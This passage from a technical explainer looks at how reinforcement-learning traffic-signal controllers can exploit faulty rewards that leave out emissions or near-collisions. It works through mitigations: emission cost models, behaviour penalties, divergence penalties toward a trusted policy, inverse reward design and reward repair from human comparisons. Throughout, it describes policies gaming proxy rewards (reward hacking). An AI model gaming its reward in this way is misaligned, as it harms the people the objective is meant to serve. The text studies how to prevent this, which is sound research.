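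Suppose a car emits 25.5 grams of carbon dioxide per stop, plus 2.62 grams per second of idling, as SUMO's default petrol car does. Under the old signals, every stop lasts 20 seconds. A model that predicts emissions from waiting time alone spreads the emissions from each stop over the wait, so it learns a rate of 2.62 + 25.5/20, or about 3.9 grams per second. This rate fits the old data perfectly. The table applies it to two new ways of delaying a driver.

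| New timing | Predicted emissions | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|
| One stop of 15 seconds | 58 g | 65 g |
| Two stops of 5 seconds | 39 g | 77 g |

A policy trained on the prediction chooses two short stops, which is the dirtier option. Adding the number of stops as a feature would help only if the recorded data included stops of different lengths. If every stop lasted 20 seconds, no regression could separate the emissions caused by stopping from those caused by waiting. Testing on randomly withheld vehicles from the same recordings would not reveal the error, because those vehicles also stopped for 20 seconds. The team has to test the model on data from the new policy, as in step 4.

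IntersectionZoo uses a learned cost model in training. Its neural networks reproduce the results of the emission model MOVES quickly enough to run inside the simulation. The networks learned from MOVES rather than from measured exhaust, so they have its errors too. However, engineers can run an emission model on any driving pattern, including patterns that current drivers rarely produce and that recorded traffic would therefore rarely contain.

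Al Rafi and colleagues tested a related procedure for differences between how vehicles move in the simulator and in deployment. It uses 100 pairs of simulated and real episodes, with SUMO standing in for the real world, to learn how to alter actions in the simulator so that their effects match those in deployment. The basic version recovered almost none of the lost travel time. A version that accounts for the learned model's uncertainty recovered about as much as the other methods in the test. The test covered vehicle dynamics rather than costs, but a team can easily apply the same precaution to a cost model by fitting several models to different parts of the data and adding a penalty wherever their predictions disagree.

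### Penalizing behaviour that causes the harm

Engineers sometimes know what causes a harm but can't compute how large it is. For example, in *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. A joint at the limit of its range can behave in ways that are hard to simulate and can damage the robot. The simulator reports the joint's angle, so the researchers penalized the controller for reaching the limit.

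They used six such penalties, with weights of 10 for joint limits, 4 for ankle roll, 2 for slipping feet, 1 for contact between parts of the robot's body, 0.4 for foot orientation and 0.1 for rapid changes in the commands to the joints. The weights don't show which penalty has the most influence, because the quantities they multiply have different scales.

A separate neural network estimates the total future penalty of each action, and training adds this estimate to the policy's objective with a small coefficient. The same policy can follow recorded movements, reach a pose or maximize a new reward without retraining. Training included the penalties for every task, so an operator doesn't have to specify them again when requesting a new one.

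In simulation, the deployable controller performed worse than an idealized version that had complete information about the robot and trained without random variations in its physics. The gap was 2.5 per cent for following movements, 10.7 per cent for reaching poses and 25.9 per cent for tasks defined by a reward. Moving the deployable controller to a second simulator changed its results by less than 7 per cent. On the real robot, it followed dances and walking movements, and recovered from pushes and falls. These results show that a controller trained with the penalties can work on hardware, but not how much the penalties contributed, because none of the comparisons changes the penalties alone. Measuring their benefit would require counting damage or joint-limit violations on real robots, using controllers trained with and without the penalties.

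For a traffic signal controller, the equivalent would be a penalty on stops, hard braking or frequent phase changes. This needs no new sensors and adds almost no computation to training, but it requires good evidence that the penalised behaviour causes the harm. Agand and colleagues cite a study in Celje, Slovenia, which found that vehicles at traffic lights produced most of their carbon dioxide while waiting and accelerating. This supports a penalty on stops and idling, but the right size for it depends on the vehicles.

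A controller can also reduce the penalized behaviour without reducing the harm. With Schumacher and colleagues' braking reward, for example, higher rewards tended to come with higher emissions, possibly because cars in a standing queue don't brake. Adding queue length to the reward made holding cars in a queue score worse. A penalty that is too strong causes a different problem. Mundane and colleagues point out that limits on phase changes make a controller more stable but slower to respond to traffic.

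### A city with trajectories but no emission sensors

Suppose a city has cameras that record each vehicle's position and speed but no emission sensors, so it can't fit a cost model to measured emissions. It could train in SUMO, but this would be much slower, and the results would still depend on an emission formula. A better first choice is to penalize idling and stops in CityFlow, and use the emission formula only to set the penalty for a stop relative to the penalty for idling.

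SUMO's formula equates a stop with about 10 seconds of idling for the default petrol car and 15 seconds for the Euro 6 diesel. The table compares two invented signal timings for the same hour of traffic. It leaves out emissions from steady driving, which are the same for both.

| | Timing P | Timing Q |
|---|---|---|
| Total idling | 12,000 s | 9,500 s |
| Stops | 600 | 900 |
| Carbon dioxide, all petrol cars | 46.7 kg | 47.8 kg |
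| Carbon dioxide, all diesel cars | 23.1 kg | 25.3 kg |

A reward based only on waiting would select Q. P emits less with either type of car, because it avoids 300 stops and adds 2,500 seconds of idling, or 8.3 seconds per avoided stop. If each avoided stop added 12 seconds of idling, P would be worse for the petrol cars and better for the diesel cars, so the city would need to know its mix of vehicles. The designers can check whether this matters by training once with a stop valued at 10 seconds of idling and again at 15. If both controllers produce similar numbers of stops and similar idling times, the city doesn't need to survey its vehicles.

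The recordings are still useful for checking the result. Before training, the city can compare the stops and idling in CityFlow with those on the street under the current signals. After a trial of the new controller, it can apply the emission formula to the new trajectories and check that throughput hasn't fallen. Neither check tests the formula. To test it, the city could drive a few cars with portable exhaust analysers through the junction under both timings.

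If the missing term were near-collisions, a fitted cost model would be the better choice. The city could calculate time to collision directly from the distance between two cars and their speeds in the same recordings, so it would already have the measurements it needs, provided it had recorded traffic under several different signal timings.

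## Limiting the harm when the term stays unmeasured

Teams that cannot compute the missing term, or anything that closely tracks it, can still keep the new controller close to one they trust, make it cautious where the written reward may be wrong, or correct the reward by asking people to compare recordings. Al Rafi and colleagues tested none of these approaches on Sim2Signal, so the evidence comes from other simulated tasks, mostly those in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*.

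### Staying near a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a trusted policy, such as a city's existing signal plan. The training reward must correlate positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that training reward earns less true reward than the trusted policy. Under this definition, a queue-trained controller with positive regret is not reward hacking if it still earns more true reward than the existing signal plan.

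The correlation between the proxy reward and the real objective can hold under the trusted policy and fail under a new one. In the highway merge task, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes until cars stop on the ramp, which human drivers rarely do. The remedy is to penalize a new policy for spending time in situations that are rare under the trusted one.

Let μ(s, a) be the share of time a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence between the new policy π and the trusted policy π₀ is

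χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ₀)² / μ₀

The division by μ₀ makes it grow fastest when π often does what π₀ rarely does. If R is the true reward, R̃ is the training reward and r is their correlation under π₀, then

ΔR/σ_R ≥ (1/r) [ ΔR̃/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Here ΔR and ΔR̃ are the new policy's gains over the trusted one, and σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the trusted policy. The bound holds only if π avoids every state and action that π₀ never visits. The simulator can supply everything inside the brackets except r, so Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximize

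J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²)

The table applies this to three invented signal policies. The training reward at each moment is 0 when the queue is short and −1 when it is long. The city's objective subtracts 0.5 for a long queue and 2 for a near-collision.

| | Trusted | Steady | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short queue, no near-collision | 40% | 56% | 30% |
| Short queue, near-collision | 10% | 14% | 40% |
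| Long queue, no near-collision | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Long queue, near-collision | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| City's score | −1.25 | −0.91 | −1.43 |
| Divergence √χ² | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Training score with penalty | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.64 |

Both new policies keep the queue short 70 per cent of the time, so the training reward alone cannot distinguish them. The risky policy does so through a combination that the trusted policy rarely produces. With r at 0.73, the penalty ranks the risky policy below the trusted policy, and the steady policy ranks highest.

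The penalty works here only because the description of each state shows whether cars are dangerously close. If the description contained only queue lengths, the steady and risky policies would have the same divergence. A team could include the speeds of CityFlow's cars and the gaps between them when it estimates χ², even if the controller observes only queues.

### Why the penalty covers visited states

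Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this penalty can miss large differences in outcomes when decisions build on one another. In their insulin example, a policy gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

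Signals at a busy junction can behave the same way. Suppose 20 cars arrive per cycle and the trusted plan lets 20 through. If a controller ends each green slightly early and lets only 19 through, each decision barely changes, but 40 extra cars are waiting after 40 cycles. A penalty on visited states would reflect the long queue. The paper also proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general lower bound on the gain in true reward.

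A road network has too many possible states to list, so the researchers train a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They use its output to estimate how much more often the new policy visits a given state and action than the other policy does, then subtract a penalty based on this ratio from the training reward.

The 2024 experiments included the highway merge task, where the proxy reward used speed instead of commute time, and the COVID task, where it omitted political cost. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with traffic rewards in thousands.

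| Training | Traffic | COVID |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Faulty reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| Penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 |
| Penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 |

All the penalties in the table use the chi-squared divergence. In the traffic task, they all prevented the disaster, and the penalty on states and actions achieved 84 per cent of the improvement available from training on the true reward. Penalizing actions alone did nearly as well, at 73 per cent. The advantage of tracking states is clearer in the COVID task, where the action penalty brought no improvement.

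The COVID result, which is also the closest to the case of an unmeasured term, is much less encouraging. The best chi-squared penalty avoided the harm but achieved only 16 per cent of the available improvement. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the paper's table reports each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. A traffic team could select the strength that way only by testing several strengths in deployment.

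### When the trusted policy already does badly

The guarantee compares the new policy with the trusted one, so it doesn't limit harm that the trusted policy already causes. At the single Bullhead City junction in Sim2Signal, the PressLight controller from direct transfer has 160 near-collisions in an hour, while the safety oracle has 64. If the PressLight controller were the trusted policy, a new controller that stayed close to it could satisfy the guarantee and still have about 160.

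The penalty can discourage the improvement a city wants, because it does not distinguish good unfamiliar situations from bad ones. For example, a fourth invented policy divides its time 68, 2, 26 and 4 per cent between the four situations in the table. It keeps queues as short as the steady policy does and reduces near-collisions from half the time to 6 per cent of it. The city would score it −0.27, by far the best result, but its penalized training score is −0.61, worse than changing nothing.

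A fixed signal plan takes only one action at each moment, so the other actions have a frequency of zero and almost any change to the plan makes the divergence infinite. To avoid this, a team could add some random variation to the trusted plan in simulation, or base the penalty on states alone. The second option is valid if the true reward depends only on the state, but in the traffic experiment it barely improved on the trusted policy.

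The correlation r is also hard to establish because calculating it requires values of the missing term. A city might count near-collisions for a few weeks under its existing signals, which would at least avoid deploying an untested controller. If r were zero or negative, the theorem would offer no protection.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but ask what is the worst true reward it allows. They train the policy to do as well as possible under that reward. With p for the standardized gain in training reward, ΔR̃/σ_R̃, their lower bound on the standardized gain in true reward is

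rp − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − p²)

Both bounds are positive under the same condition, p > √((1 − r²)χ²), so they certify the same policies, but the newer one gives a more accurate figure for the gain. For the steady policy, the older bound guarantees an improvement of 0.20 in the city's score, and the newer one guarantees 0.34, which is the actual improvement.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with uncertain weights. This rules out implausible rewards and shows which features could do the most damage, which may help designers revise the reward. But it also assumes that no feature is missing. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption by evaluating policies on features absent from training, such as the political cost. The general version lost little performance in the worst case, while the version restricted to known features did worse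 than before. The general version is therefore safer for a team that knows CityFlow leaves something out.

They also found that the original method often trained its second network too little, so the policy still visited situations that the trusted policy never did. Training that network more reduced these visits. Their worst-case scores exclude runs that enter such situations, and they report the frequency of those runs separately. Judging a policy requires both figures, because the harm from an unmeasured term could be unlimited in the excluded runs. They found no principled way to choose r and searched over several values.

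### Treating the written reward as evidence

A team can also keep the possibility of a faulty reward in view while the controller makes its decisions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the reward that designers write as evidence about what they want, interpreted in the light of the environment they had in mind. The procedure is:

1. Train on the written reward, with weights w̃, in the designers' environment, and record the average features φ̃ of the resulting behaviour.
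2. For each candidate set of true weights w, calculate how likely the designers would be to write w̃. The method takes this likelihood to be proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), so rewards that produce good behaviour in training are likely choices. A higher β assumes more skilful designers.
3. Combine the likelihoods with a prior to get a probability for each candidate.
4. Draw a sample of candidates w₁, w₂ and so on from these probabilities.
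5. In a new environment, choose the plan ξ that does best under its least favourable candidate:

ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The likelihood in step 2 needs a normalizing constant that covers every reward the designers might have written, and each of those rewards requires solving a planning problem. The researchers approximate the constant by sampling. Alternatively, they infer the reward as if the designers had supplied β demonstrations of the behaviour from step 1.

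The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. Adding the same amount to a feature everywhere doesn't change any real preference, but it can change which plan looks worst. In preliminary tests, the best results came from measuring features relative to their training average and from taking the worst candidate separately at each step. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes similar options, including a preference for actions whose reward varies little between candidates.

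The 2017 experiments used small grid maps. A designer rewards a robot for reaching a target over dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. Lava never appeared in training, so a reward that penalizes it would have produced the same training behaviour as one that ignores it. Because both rewards remain probable, the cautious planner goes around the lava, while a robot that follows the written reward may drive through it.

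### Can caution cover a term with no feature?

In a harder version of the experiment, the designer had no indicator for lava, and the robot still avoided it. But the robot received 50 numbers describing each patch of ground, whose distribution was different for lava. When the researchers first passed these numbers through a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and target, the method worked much less well, because the classifier discarded much of the information that made lava look unfamiliar.

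A traffic reward based only on queue counts discards even more information. Two hours with the same queue counts get the same score under every candidate reward, so no planning rule based on those counts can rank the safer hour higher.

Adding a related feature, such as how often the lights change, creates a less obvious problem. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), says more explicitly that the designers know the true reward implicitly and approximately optimize it in the training environment. Traffic engineers working in CityFlow cannot do this for the part of the true reward that concerns near-collisions, because they never see near-collisions in the simulator.

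The three-policy example shows how this misleads the inference. Suppose the designers wrote a reward that leads to policy A, with a queue cost of 1.0 and three phase switches, when they could have written one that leads to policy B, with a queue cost of 1.2 and one switch. Their choice was better by 0.2 if the true reward ignores switches, but worse by 0.8 if it subtracts 0.5 for each switch. With β at 5 and equal prior probabilities, the method gives only about a 2 per cent probability that switches matter, because it treats the designers' choice as evidence that they did not care about switches, when in fact they did not know switches mattered.

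The team could correct this by specifying which outcomes the designers could not observe, so that their choice does not count as evidence about those outcomes. A penalty on switches would then remain plausible under the prior, and the planner would avoid frequent switching. But this requires someone to already suspect that switches stand for a hidden harm, and that person could penalize switches directly.

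Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that cautious planning also avoids good things that are unfamiliar, such as a pot of gold. A signal controller might avoid an unusual timing that would safely clear traffic after a football match.

### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Comparisons between recordings can supply information that the written reward lacks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designers' reward and learn a correction to it, g(s, a, s′), which depends on a state, an action and the next state. Each round has four steps:

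1. Train a policy on the written reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Record several runs of this policy and of a reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in every pair that contains one run of each.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers so far, then start the next round.

The fit uses a standard model in which the probability of preferring run 1 is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is run 1's total corrected reward minus run 2's. Many corrections can explain the same answers, so the loss includes two extra terms to narrow the choice. The first keeps the correction small on pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The second keeps the correction small on the better run when the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, so training tends to lower the worse run's reward instead of raising the better run's.

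In a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, leaving out these terms raised the reward for whatever the mediocre reference policy did. The new policy copied that behavior and stopped exploring the rest of the grid.

The experiments tested the method on four tasks. A program made all the comparisons in place of people, sampling each answer from a formula based on the true reward.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Runs per policy | Comparisons per round |
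|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge | Speed replaces commute time | 19 | 361 |
| Tomato grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | 19 | 361 |
| Insulin | Cost replaces health risk | 39 | 1,521 |
| COVID | Political cost left out | 79 | 6,241 |

The task with a missing cost used by far the most comparisons, although the researchers chose these numbers partly to limit computing time and did not look for the minimum number needed. At one minute per comparison, a round of the COVID task would take a person about 104 hours.

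On every task, the repaired reward led to a policy better than the reference. Over nine seeds, the method significantly outperformed each of the four comparison-based alternatives in at least one round on every task except the highway merge, where it did about as well as learning an entire reward from comparisons. None of the alternatives significantly outperformed it on any task once the comparisons began.

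It also did better than the penalty for leaving a trusted policy, even though the researchers tuned that penalty using the true reward. The reference policies were far from optimal. On the insulin and highway tasks, for example, they imitated a handful of demonstrations. A weak reference limits a policy that has to stay close to it, but can still provide a useful contrast for comparisons. The method worked nearly as well with a randomly initialized reference, but not with a completely random written reward, so it depends on designers getting part of the objective right.

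Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes that the answers contain no errors, the comparisons cover every run the policies can produce, and the fitted reward agrees with every answer. It does not show that the policy is the best possible. If the new controller has 300 near-collisions an hour and the reference has 400, people will prefer the new one, and the corrected reward may already rank it higher. The repair can then stop, even if another policy would have had 170.

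### What people can judge from a recording

In these experiments, the true reward could influence the answers even when a viewer would not have noticed the difference, and a viewer cannot see carbon dioxide in a recording. An instrument or emission formula could show which hour was cleaner, but it would do so by producing a number for each hour, which is more informative than a comparison.

Near-collisions are visible on video, but a short recording contains so few that chance can make the safer policy look worse. At the Tempe junction, PressLight's direct-transfer policy has 259 near-collisions in an hour and its safety oracle has 173, or about 22 and 14 in five minutes. If near-collisions occur independently, the safer policy would have the higher count in roughly one of every nine pairs of five-minute recordings, even if viewers counted perfectly. With one-minute recordings, chance would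 mislead viewers in about three of every ten pairs.

Errors of this size can reduce performance. In the tomato task, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the answers, so that a pair previously ranked correctly 90 per cent of the time would be ranked correctly only 75 per cent. Longer recordings would reduce the errors, but viewers might judge a whole hour by its queues, which are easier to see than near-collisions. Showing them a list of detected near-collisions would help, but it would require the detector.

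The correction must also work in the training simulator. People might correctly prefer the safer of two street recordings, but a correction that receives only queue counts cannot represent what makes it safer. It would need the gaps and speeds that CityFlow tracks, and these would have to relate to danger in a similar way in the simulator and on the street.

### The three methods on one controller

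Suppose engineers want shorter queues at the Tempe junction and already trust PressLight's direct-transfer policy, which has an average queue of 11.3 vehicles. The efficiency oracle reduces that to 5.1 but raises near-collisions from 259 to 404. Judging by its score, the safety oracle's queue is about nine vehicles.

| Method | What engineers must supply | Guarantee | Visible performance given up |
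|---|---|---|---|
| Staying near the trusted policy | An estimate of r and states that reflect danger | No worse than the trusted policy if the bound is positive | Queue reductions that need unfamiliar traffic states |
| Inverse reward design | Relevant features, a prior and a model of the designers | None for a term without a feature | Queue reductions that look risky under any plausible reward |
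| Reward repair | A reference policy, recordings and comparisons | No worse than the reference once the policy settles, if answers are error-free | As much as the people comparing recordings would accept |

Staying near the trusted policy is the easiest method to apply here, but it would mainly limit the increase in near-collisions. As a rough guide to the trade-off, alternating hourly between the direct-transfer policy and the efficiency oracle would give an average queue of 8.2 vehicles and about 330 near-collisions an hour. A policy penalized for departing from the trusted one might do better than this mixture, but its training would not push it towards the safety oracle's 173 near-collisions an hour.

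Inverse reward design suits this junction least, because near-collisions also occur during training, where the designers cannot see them. Reward repair is the only one of the three that adds new information about near-collisions, so it has the best chance of reducing them below 259. With 19 runs per policy, each round would use 38 of the benchmark's 100 SUMO episodes, so the engineers could run two rounds. They would also have to vary the traffic between runs, because otherwise all 19 runs of a fixed policy would be identical.
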